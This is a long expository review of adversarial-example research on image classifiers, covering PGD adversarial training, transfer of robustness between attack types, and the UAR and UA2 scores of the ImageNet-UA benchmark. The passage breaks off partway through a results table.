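# Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries: Why Defenses Tuned to Known Attacks Can Fail on New Ones

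## Defenses built for one known attack, and the first signs that they do not transfer (to mid-2019)

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and they usually report the share of test images that a defended model still classifies correctly under attack. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Daniel Kang, Yi Sun, Dan Hendrycks, Tom Brown and Jacob Steinhardt argued that this figure is misleadingly high when the test uses the same kind of attack that the designers had prepared for, and proposed also testing defenses on kinds of attack that the designers had not used. Their argument built on about two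 years of results in which defenses against one attack gave little or no protection against another.

### Adversarial examples

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference, but the label from an ImageNet classifier changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review that reprints the picture.

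The direction of each shift came from the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's answer gets worse. With x for the image, y for its correct label, θ for the model's parameters and L for the loss, the altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

This attack, the fast gradient sign method, works with such small shifts because an image has so many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. For a fixed ε, that change grows with n, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values.

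Goodfellow and colleagues also tried generating such images during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate of one type of network on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The method, now called adversarial training, became the basis for most of the defenses discussed below.

### Threat models, PGD and the min-max problem

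Nobody can test a claim of robustness without knowing what the attacker may do. The statement that settles this is the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the attacker's goals (any error at all, or one particular wrong label, which makes the attack "targeted"), knowledge (in the "white-box" case, everything about the model) and capabilities. For images, the capabilities usually take the form of an L_p ball, the set of all images x′ within a distance ε of the original:

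‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε.

The L_∞ norm limits the largest change to any pixel value, L_2 limits the Euclidean length of the change, and L_1 limits the sum of the absolute values of the changes. An L_∞ attacker can therefore alter every pixel slightly, while an L_1 attacker can alter a few pixels by a large amount. The budget ε is the distortion size, and its scale differs between norms.

L_p balls are easy to compute with, but they leave out some changes that people barely notice. Two images that are very close in an L_p norm do look alike, but *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) points out that an image rotated by a few degrees also looks the same to a person, even though its L_p distance from the original can be large. Carlini and colleagues call the L_p threat model "highly limited" but still defend it, arguing that a model that fails inside an L_p ball will almost certainly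 fail against more realistic attackers too.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual mathematical form. Let S be the set of allowed changes δ. The designer looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that does the most damage to this image. The outer minimum is the designer's problem, averaged over images. For a neural network no practical method solves the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point in the allowed set, PGD repeats the step

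xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where α is a step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed image. Adversarial training then alternates between running PGD against the current model and updating the model on the images that PGD produced.

The case for relying on PGD was empirical. When PGD searched from 100,000 random starting points around the same image, it ended at many different places with nearly the same loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a model that resists PGD will resist any other attack that uses only gradients. Their MNIST model had 98.8% accuracy on clean (unattacked) images and 89.3% against their strongest PGD attack at ε = 0.3, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under attack at ε = 8 on a scale of 255. These results concern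 how well an attacker can search a fixed set S. Mądry and colleagues used the L_∞ ball as S and left broader notions of visual similarity to later research.

### Three ways a robustness claim can fail

An accuracy of 89.3% under attack is the accuracy under the best attack tried so far. Such a figure can mislead in three different ways.

A defense can fail against a stronger search within the same threat model. The defense Adversarial Logit Pairing trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. Its designers reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted L_∞ attacks at ε = 16/255. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) allowed the same changes to the image but ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps, compared with the default of 20 in the designers' code, and measured 0.6% accuracy. The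 designers replied that their figure came from other, unreleased models, so the two numbers may not describe the same network.

An adaptive attack also stays within the threat model, but the attacker has seen the complete defense and designs the attack to exploit how it works. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven depended on making gradients useless to the attacker. They circumvented six of these completely and one partially. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros that changes in steps, so it has no usable gradient. The attackers used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients instead. The defense's designers had reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for thermometer encoding combined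 with adversarial training. The attack reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved alone. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of plain adversarial training below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

The 2019 argument concerns the remaining problem, attack types outside the threat model. A defense can survive every search of its L_∞ ball and still fail against image changes that the ball excludes. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) showed this within months of the MNIST result. The Mądry group had issued a public challenge to attack its model, with changes limited to 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen dropped the limit and used an attack that keeps a mixture of the L_1 and L_2 sizes small. They generated their images on undefended networks and then tested them on the defended one. When they aimed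 at a randomly chosen wrong label, 98.5% of attempts succeeded, with an average L_1 change of 93. The best PGD setting succeeded 68.5% of the time and needed an L_1 change of 188. Some pixels in the L_1-based images went from black to white, yet Sharma and Chen judged the visible distortion to be minimal, based on sample pictures and not on tests with people.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured the smallest change to an image that makes the same defended model misclassify it. That change was as small as for undefended networks in both L_2 distance and L_0 distance (the number of changed pixels).

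This seems to contradict Mądry and colleagues, who had reported that their MNIST model kept good accuracy under quite large L_2 changes. The discrepancy comes from how the attacks search for adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that the first layer of an L_∞-trained MNIST network acts as a threshold, with its strongest filters responding only when a pixel value exceeds 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, well below that threshold, so the gradient gives no information about which of them to push over it. Against L_2 attacks of size 2, a model they trained in this way kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predictions and not its gradients. The apparent transfer of robustness from L_∞ to L_2 was mostly the result of a weak search. Any study of transfer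 runs this risk, because the attacks it uses have usually been tuned less than the attack the defense was built for.

Some researchers do not count a successful attack from outside the threat model as a failure of the defense. Carlini and colleagues consider such a result useful research but "not a break", because the designers never claimed to resist that attack. Tramèr and Boneh likewise find it somewhat unfair to say that the Mądry model "overfits", since it does what it was trained to do. They are right about blame, but this does not help someone decide whether to rely on the model, because a real attacker has no reason to stay within the threat model. Carlini and colleagues partly anticipate the later argument for testing against unforeseen attacks. In their checklist, they warn against testing a defense only with the attack used in training. For defenses that promise general robustness,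 they recommend testing with rotations, common image corruptions and random noise, provided that nobody trains on them.

### Can one model resist several attack types?

If the trouble is that training covers only one attack, a natural response is to train against several. Tramèr and Boneh asked how far this can work, and they began by separating two ways to score a model against n attack types with allowed sets S₁, …, Sₙ. Write R(f; S) for the share of inputs on which an attacker restricted to S can make the classifier f err. Then

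average error = (1/n) · [ R(f; S₁) + … + R(f; Sₙ) ],

worst-case error = R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ).

Under the worst-case measure, the attacker picks the most damaging attack type for each input, so the worst-case error is never below the average. For example, if each of two attacks defeats a model on a different half of the images, the average error is 50% and the worst-case error is 100%. Tramèr and Boneh consider the worst-case measure more natural for security, but use the average because it most clearly shows the trade-off between robustness to one attack and robustness to another.

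They then constructed a task in which the two goals conflict. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The d weak features x₁, …, x_d are independent normal variables with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small. By Theorem 1, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2 over two attacks, an L_∞ attack with budget 2η and an L_1 attack with budget 2, which is no better than always answering +1.

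For example, take d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, and let x₀ match the label 95% of the time. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but for label +1 the sum of all of them has mean 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 and standard deviation √10,000 = 100. A classifier that predicts the sign of the sum is wrong only when the sum is more than two standard deviations below its mean, so it is right about 97.7% of the time. The L_∞ attacker can shift every feature by 0.04, which moves the mean from 200 to −200 and reduces accuracy to about 2.3%. The L_1 attacker can change the features by a total of only 2, so the sum moves by at most 2 and accuracy stays at 97.6%.

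By contrast, a classifier that answers with the sign of x₀ resists the L_∞ attack but fails under the L_1 attack. A shift of 0.04 cannot turn +1 into −1, so its accuracy stays at 95% under the L_∞ attack. The L_1 attacker uses the whole budget on x₀ and flips its sign whenever it matches the label, which reduces accuracy to zero. The average error over the two attacks is 50.1% for the classifier that uses the sum and 52.5% for the one that uses x₀.

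No classifier can beat this bound, however it combines the features. Consider an input with label +1 after the L_∞ attacker has reversed its weak features, and an input with label −1 after the L_1 attacker has reversed its strong feature. In both, x₀ has the distribution it normally has for label +1, and the weak features have the distribution they normally have for label −1. Since the two inputs have the same distribution, any classifier answers +1 equally often on each, and that answer is right for the first input and wrong for the second. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 1, and stronger attacks within the same budgets can only lower them. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar bound, slightly below 1/2, for L_∞ noise paired with small rotations and translations.

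The theorem holds for this distribution at these budgets. It does not prove that robustness to L_∞ and robustness to L_1 conflict for natural images, because a photograph may contain features that neither attacker can reverse within budget, in which case the argument does not apply. Tramèr and Boneh note that their distribution is far simpler than real data, and they describe other settings of the same task in which a non-linear model can resist both attacks.

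They measured the loss in accuracy directly on real images. They trained some models against one attack type and others against all types together, using whichever attack did the most damage for each training image. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,000 test images.

| Training | MNIST: L_∞ | MNIST: L_1 | MNIST: L_2 | MNIST: worst case | CIFAR-10: L_∞ | CIFAR-10: L_1 | CIFAR-10: worst case |
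|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L_∞ | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L_1 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| L_2 | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 | – | – | – |
| All listed types | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

On MNIST, a model trained against L_∞ attacks scored 12.1% against L_1 attacks, no better than the 12.4% of an undefended model. On CIFAR-10, the L_1-trained model scored 53.4% against L_∞ attacks, three quarters of what direct L_∞ training achieved, but the L_∞-trained model scored only 16.4% against L_1 attacks. How much robustness transfers therefore depends on the dataset and the direction of transfer, and the MNIST result that began the discussion is close to the worst case.

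Training one model on all the attack types helped, but with some loss of robustness. If the attack types did not conflict, a single model's worst-case accuracy could at best match that of the weakest specialized model, which was 71.8% on MNIST and 66.2% on CIFAR-10. The jointly trained models reached 52.4% and 61.1%. The five-point loss on CIFAR-10 is modest, and part of the much larger loss on MNIST comes from the threshold effect described above. But the computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of attack types, and the designer has to know the types beforehand. Even knowing every type may not be enough, because an attacker can combine them. When the attacker applied a partial rotation together with reduced L_∞ noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% for a CIFAR-10 model trained on both attacks, and from 83.8% to 62.6% for its MNIST counterpart.

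### Thirty-two attacks on ImageNet models

These experiments used small images and one distortion size per attack type. In May 2019, Kang, Sun and three colleagues, who later created the benchmark, published a broader study, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at full resolution. They tested five attack types: L_∞, L_2, L_1, a JPEG attack that applies an L_∞ limit to the coefficients of JPEG compression instead of to pixels, and an elastic attack that warps the image by moving pixels along a smoothed field of small displacements. Six or seven distortion sizes for each type gave 32 attacks. They trained models against each type over a range of sizes, then ran all 32 attacks on every model.

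Elastic warping produced the clearest failure. Training against it at ε ≥ 4 generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that strength but lowered accuracy against all the other attacks. A designer who tested such a model only on strong warping would not notice that it had become more vulnerable to the other attacks. The pattern held across distortion sizes, so it does not depend on one choice of ε.

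Kang and colleagues also compared L_2 training with L_∞ training, the customary choice. Over matched ranges, L_2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against L_∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all the other types. The result is evidence that robustness partly transfers, and that it transfers more widely from some training attacks than from others. A test on L_∞ attacks alone would have ranked L_∞ training first, despite its narrower protection.

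The choice of distortion sizes mattered as much as the choice of attacks. In this study, ε ranged from 1 to 32 for an L_∞ attack and from 150 to 4,800 for an L_2 attack, and one cannot tell from the numbers alone which values are equally hard to resist. Kang and colleagues therefore set each range by two rules. At the smallest ε, a model trained against the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary model on clean images. At the largest, the attack should substantially reduce accuracy even after such training, or distort the image enough to confuse people. To show the effect of a poorly chosen range, they removed the small sizes for L_1, JPEG and elastic attacks and the large sizes for L_∞ and L_2. L_1 then appeared to be the strongest of the pixel-based attacks, and training against other types appeared to give almost no protection against warping. With the full range restored, L_1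 no longer appeared strongest, and training against other types did protect against weak warping. A poor choice of ε can therefore make a test of transfer misleading, as can a weak search that hides real failures.

The models would probably have scored lower against an untargeted attacker, because every attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Kang and colleagues were also not confident that their search had fully solved the elastic problem, even though they gave it 100 steps and the other attack types 50. Neither caveat accounts for the main elastic result, since a better search for warps would not restore the accuracy that elastic training lost against the other types. They recommended testing defenses on diverse attack types and distortion sizes, but a grid of 32 columns does not rank two defenses, so later in 2019 they introduced the UAR measure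 to reduce the results to a score.

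## The UAR measure and the first ImageNet-UA (2019–2020)

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* announced UAR (Unforeseen Attack Robustness) on August 22, 2019. UAR compares a model's accuracy under one attack with the accuracy of models trained against that attack. The paper behind the announcement, Kang, Sun and colleagues' *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), at first suggested four attack types as a starting point for more diverse testing. A June 2020 revision expanded this suggestion into ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six held-out attacks, and added mUAR, the mean UAR over the six.

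### The argument

The argument is that attackers do not limit themselves to L_p-bounded perturbations, defenders do not know which attacks they will face, and robustness to the attack used in training may not transfer to others. Accuracy under the training attack therefore overstates how safe a model will be in use.

Kang and colleagues base their claim about real attackers on *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), in which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes and found no compelling case. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate it. A spammer composes an image from scratch, and a person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

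These examples support a broader conclusion than the one ImageNet-UA tests. Its attacks all distort a given photograph, whereas the spammer doesn't start from one.

Kang and colleagues argue that defenders cannot know future attacks, and give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. The maker of an ad blocker can retrain it in response, which Gilmer and colleagues call a reactive defense. A proactive defense must anticipate the attack. Kang and colleagues' argument therefore matters most where an attack does serious harm before anyone can retrain the model.

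The premise about transfer is empirical, and the earlier experiments had given mixed results. If robustness to one attack always transferred fully to others, testing a defense on the attack it was trained against would be enough. The less robustness transfers, the more such a test overstates safety, so UAR measures the amount of transfer.

### Six held-out attacks

Kang and colleagues define an unforeseen attack as one that the defense's designer does not know about and that a person would judge to leave the true label unchanged. ImageNet-UA allows the designer to know about L_∞ and L_2 attacks and holds out six others: L_1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. Kang and colleagues wanted attacks that gradient descent could optimize quickly on any ImageNet model. Many existing attacks outside the L_p family were hard to use for general testing because they needed an auxiliary image generator,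 a brute-force search or a physical object such as printed eyeglasses. They count four of the six held-out attacks as new.

- **JPEG**, already part of the May 2019 study, runs PGD on the compression coefficients, rounds them and converts the result back to pixels. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack uses a differentiable substitute.
- **Fog** starts from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw random clouds by repeatedly subdividing a grid and filling in the midpoints. The attack optimizes the algorithm's parameters, so that the fog is thick where it does the most damage.
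- **Snow** places small flakes at random locations and optimizes their brightness and direction.
- **Gabor** covers the image with Gabor noise, a texture built from many small striped patches that fade at the edges. The attack optimizes properties such as the orientation and bandwidth of the stripes.

The optimization matters more than the weather effects. Random versions of the same fog or snow barely affected classifiers, while optimized versions caused confident errors. In the Snow attack, optimization made the flakes fainter, but they still did more damage than heavy random snowfall.

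The L_1 attack is less clearly unforeseen, because it belongs to the same family as the L_∞ and L_2 attacks that the designer may use. The first version of the paper reported that L_p attacks give highly correlated results. One sixth of the mUAR therefore measures transfer to an attack similar to the training attack.

### Calibrating distortion sizes

As in the May 2019 study, Kang and colleagues calibrated each attack by how hard it is to resist, using a measure called Adversarial Training Accuracy (ATA). ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy that a reference network reaches against attack A at size ε after training against A, possibly at a different size. For ImageNet-100, the 100-class subset used earlier, the reference network is a ResNet-50. Calibrating on undefended models would not work as well, because attacks fully use a large budget only against strong defenses.

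Kang and colleagues kept their earlier rules for the smallest and largest sizes and added thresholds. A model trained against the attack should have accuracy within 3 points of ordinary clean accuracy (about 87%) at the smallest size and below 25% at the largest, unless the images confuse people first. Within this range, they repeatedly doubled ε and measured ATA at each size. They then chose the six sizes whose ATA values had the smallest total absolute difference from the six values for the L_∞ attack. For Gabor, they tested ten sizes from 6.25 to 3,200 and kept 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600.

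The resulting ATA values, which Kang and colleagues also published with their code, are as follows, in percent.

| Attack | ε₁ (smallest) | ε₂ | ε₃ | ε₄ | ε₅ | ε₆ (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_∞ (reference) | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 |
| L_1 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 36.1 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 |
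| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 |
| Snow | 84.0 | 81.1 | 77.7 | 65.6 | 59.5 | 41.2 |
| Gabor | 84.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 | 66.2 | 44.7 | 14.6 |

The match is close at the smaller sizes but less so at the larger ones. At the largest size, a model trained against Fog classifies 64.7% of images correctly, compared with 12.9% for L_∞ and 1.1% for JPEG.

### From accuracies to a score

Write Acc(A, ε, M) for the accuracy of model M under attack A at size ε. Then

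UAR(A) = 100 × [ Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M) ] / [ ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆) ],

mUAR = (1/6) · [ UAR(L_1) + UAR(Elastic) + UAR(JPEG) + UAR(Fog) + UAR(Snow) + UAR(Gabor) ].

A UAR near 100 means the model resists the attack about as well as a model whose designer knew the attack in advance. Scores can exceed 100 because the ATA values stay fixed even when the tested network is larger or better. Since the ATA values are public, scoring a new model on one attack takes six test runs and no adversarial training.

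Suppose a new defense has accuracies of 80, 70, 40, 20, 5 and 0% against the Elastic attack at six increasing distortion sizes. These add up to 215, and the Elastic ATA values add up to 402.3, so the UAR is 100 × 215/402.3, or about 53. Testing only at the smallest size would have given 100 × 80/85.9, or about 93, and testing only at the largest would have given 0, so an evaluator could make this defense look nearly perfect or worthless by choosing which size to test.

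Dividing one sum by another also keeps the score stable when ATA is close to zero at some attack size. If a model kept 5% accuracy under the largest JPEG attack, where ATA is 1.1%, the ratio at that size would be 455. That would add 76 points to an average of six separate ratios, but only 1.4 points to the UAR.

The drawback of this stability is that the score depends mostly on weak attacks. The four smallest sizes account for 80% of the Elastic total and 90% of the JPEG total, so a model can fail completely at the two largest sizes and still score well.

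### What the 48 models showed

Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on ImageNet-100, each against one of eight attacks (the six held-out attacks plus L_∞ and L_2), and tested every model against all eight. As in their May 2019 study, each attack pushed the model toward a particular wrong class. The table shows the main results for L_∞ and L_2 training.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR(L_∞) | UAR(L_2) | mUAR |
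|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L_∞, ε = 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L_∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L_∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L_∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L_∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L_2, ε = 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L_2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L_2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
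| L_2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

The L_∞ rows support the 2019 argument most directly. As the training ε increased from 4 to 32, UAR(L_∞) rose from 72.1 to 88.1 while mUAR fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A designer who tested only against L_∞ attacks would have counted the stronger training as an improvement, although it made the model more vulnerable to the held-out attacks on average. Part of the fall in mUAR is probably due to the drop in clean accuracy from 83.9% to 70.8%, since a model that misclassifies more ordinary images will also misclassify more attacked ones. But lower clean accuracy cannot explain the whole fall, because L_2 training at ε = 4,800 reduced clean accuracy even further and still produced an mUAR of 50.5.

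L_2 training reached an mUAR of 50.7, compared with 42.3 for the best L_∞ model. However, the two methods score similarly at a clean accuracy of about 84%, and L_2 training scores higher only when the designer accepts a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary images.

Adding more attacks to training did not help much. Joint training against L_∞ and L_2 reached an mUAR of 50.9, about the same as L_2 training alone. Other pairs did worse. A model trained jointly against L_∞ at ε = 8 and L_1 at ε = 306,000 had a UAR of 44 against L_∞ and 62 against L_1, while a model trained against L_1 alone at the same ε had 59 and 87. The joint model was less robust to L_∞ than the L_1 model, even though its training included L_∞ attacks.

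In the first version of the paper, Kang and colleagues traced this failure to overfitting. Two models, each trained jointly against L_∞ at ε = 8 and Elastic at ε = 4 and differing only in random seed, classified about 90% of the attacked training images correctly. On new images, one scored 35% against L_∞ and 74% against Elastic, while the other scored 47% and 44%. Models trained separately against each attack had scored 74% and 76%. At small distortion sizes, jointly trained models came close to separately trained ones. The poor results therefore reflect the difficulty of joint training on 100 classes more than an inherent conflict of the kind that Tramèr and Boneh had proved for their artificial task.

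AugMix provided some robustness without using any attacks in training. It trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, and it scored 23.2, compared with 13.2 for its baseline. This 10-point gain was smaller than the gain of almost 37 points from L_2 training.

Kang and colleagues also checked whether ordinary image corruptions, which take much less computation to apply, could replace the attacks as a test. The first version of the paper reports results on 19 corruptions at five severity levels. Training against stronger JPEG attacks improved robustness to those attacks but lowered accuracy on images with ordinary JPEG compression, so testing only on corruptions would not have revealed the improvement.

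### Is this "little robustness"?

Taken at face value, the scores do not support the 2020 abstract's statement that existing defenses provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". Without using any of the six attacks, L_∞ training tripled the mUAR of an undefended model, and L_2 training raised it from 14.0 to 50.7, about half of what a designer with advance knowledge of each attack would have achieved.

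The weighting of distortion sizes makes the phrase easier to defend. A hypothetical model that matched the ATA values at the two smallest sizes of every held-out attack, but got every image wrong at the other four, would have an mUAR of 42, the same as the best L_∞ model. The real models may not behave this way, but a score of 42 or 50 does not rule it out. The paper includes a similar example, in which a model trained against L_2 at ε = 9,600 appeared to defend well against weak Elastic attacks, but stronger ones showed that its robustness did not transfer.

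*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) provides an outside check that does not use ATA. The researchers matched attacks by how visible the changes are. Participants saw two images for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and judged whether they were the same. The researchers used about 14,000 of these judgments to set small, medium and large attack sizes that were about equally noticeable across attack types. The table below shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100 at the medium size. StAdv is a spatial attack that warps the image. The last column counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all five attacks in the study: L_∞, L_2, JPEG, StAdv and a recoloring attack.

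| Training | JPEG | StAdv | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L_∞ | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| L_2 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 12.3 |
| The tested attack itself | 74.8 | 65.3 | – |

L_2 training gave about a third as much protection against warping as training on warping itself, and three quarters as much against JPEG as training on JPEG. L_∞ training gave little protection against either. Robustness to one attack can therefore transfer to others, but unevenly, and the amount depends heavily on the attack used in training.

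The last column shows worst-case accuracy. The mUAR is an average, so a model can have a fairly high mUAR even if one of the six attacks defeats it almost every time. "Little robustness" therefore fairly describes L_∞ training against strong attacks or against an attacker who can choose among methods. It understates the robustness from L_2 training, and it is wrong for weak attacks of a single type.

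### Can a published attack still be unforeseen?

Anyone can download the six attacks, so designers can know exactly what the test contains. Kang and colleagues therefore advise against training on any of the six before reporting an mUAR, though they encourage training on other attacks. They compare the suite to tests for distribution shift, where researchers customarily keep the test conditions out of training. They do not claim that the suite covers every conceivable attack.

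The rule against training on the six attacks doesn't stop designers from using them to choose a defense. A designer can try twenty methods and publish the one with the highest mUAR. The rule also permits training on a close imitation of an attack, such as simulated rain in place of snow. An mUAR is therefore most informative when the designer finished the defense before looking at the benchmark.

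A fixed suite has a further weakness. Carlini and colleagues consider a test with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", because existing attacks and their settings were tuned on existing defenses and may fail against a new one for incidental reasons. ImageNet-UA is only partly adaptive, since its attacks follow the gradients of the model under test but are not redesigned for a defense that makes those gradients useless. Kang and colleagues acknowledged the problem in the first version, calling their method a supplement to the existing guidelines for testing defenses. Repeating the attacks with 50 steps instead of 200 changed their results only slightly, but they cautioned that a far longer search might show even less transfer than they had measured.

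A low mUAR is therefore stronger evidence than a high one, because a low score comes from attacks that succeeded, while a high score may only mean that these attacks were badly suited to the defense. Adding more and stronger attacks would help, but *Position* (2024), a later paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that such testing can take a lot of resources. It also finds that researchers still understand little about which other attacks a defense will resist if it resists one, so a good average over six attacks is weak evidence of how the defense will perform against a seventh.

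## The rebuilt ImageNet-UA and what raised its scores (2020–2023, with later checks)

In October 2023, Kang and colleagues released a rewritten version of their paper, with Maximilian Kaufmann as the new first author. They kept the title and the rule against training on the test attacks, but replaced the score and most of the attacks. The new ImageNet-UA uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes and has nineteen attacks, none of which is an ordinary L_p attack on pixels.

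Eight core attacks determine the score. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor remain from the 2020 version, and L_1 was dropped. The four new ones are Wood, which lays a pattern of rings over the image; Glitch, which grays the image and shifts its colors within horizontal bars; Kaleidoscope, which adds colored polygons; and Pixel, which averages the color within square blocks. Designers may use the other eleven attacks, including Fog, to tune a defense. This partly addresses the objection to published suites, because designers no longer need the test attacks to choose settings.

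### One recipe for all the attacks

Each attack consists of a function A that distorts an image x according to a set of hidden variables δ. The attacker may produce any image in the set

S = { A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε },

where p is 2 or ∞, depending on the attack. The L_p limit now applies to the hidden variables and not to the pixels, so a small δ can change many pixels by a large amount.

In the Wood attack, the function sin(√(u² + v²)), where u and v are positions in the image, draws concentric rings like wood grain. The hidden variables δ change the rings by altering the function's inputs. The attack overlays the rings on the photograph, runs the classifier and computes the loss. Every step is differentiable, so the attack can trace the gradient of the loss back through the classifier and the ring pattern to δ. PGD then runs for 80 steps on δ instead of the pixels. At medium strength, no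 entry of δ may exceed 0.05.

As in the 2020 version, most of the drop in accuracy comes from the gradient search. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. The gradient search also changes which models look robust. Under random versions of the core attacks, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2%, ahead of an L_2-trained one at 43.2% and an L_∞-trained one at 40.6%. Under the optimized versions, both adversarially trained models scored higher than the ordinary one.

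### UA2 and the human check

The new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy (UA2), is a plain average over the eight core attacks:

UA2 = (1/8) · Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f),

where Acc(A, ε_A, f) is the accuracy of classifier f under attack A at size ε_A. Each attack has a low, a medium and a high size, and UA2 refers to the medium one unless stated otherwise.

The 2023 paper never mentions mUAR, so it gives no reason for replacing it. UA2 has the practical advantage of needing no ATA values, and so no adversarially trained reference models. But without those models, a low UA2 may mean either that robustness transferred poorly or that even a model trained on the attack would have failed.

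For comparison with the models, human raters labeled clean and attacked images. They chose from several labels or marked the image as too corrupted, and the majority answer of four raters counted. They labeled 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones correctly. Accuracy was lowest on Glitch, with 80.2% labeled correctly and 16.0% marked corrupted or ambiguous. On the other seven attacks, it ranged from 90.0% to 93.4%. The models had a harder task because they had to choose among 1,000 classes, but the attacks left most images recognizable to people.

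### L_p training and larger models

The table shows results for seven models, in percent. ViT and ConvNeXt are newer network designs than ResNet-50. DINOv2 is a large model that learned general image features from unlabeled pictures.

| Model and adversarial training | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Accuracy under the most damaging core attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |
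| ResNet-50, L_∞ at 8/255 | 54.5 | 10.0 | 0.7 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, L_2 at 5 | 56.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 (Kaleidoscope) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, none | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 (JPEG) |
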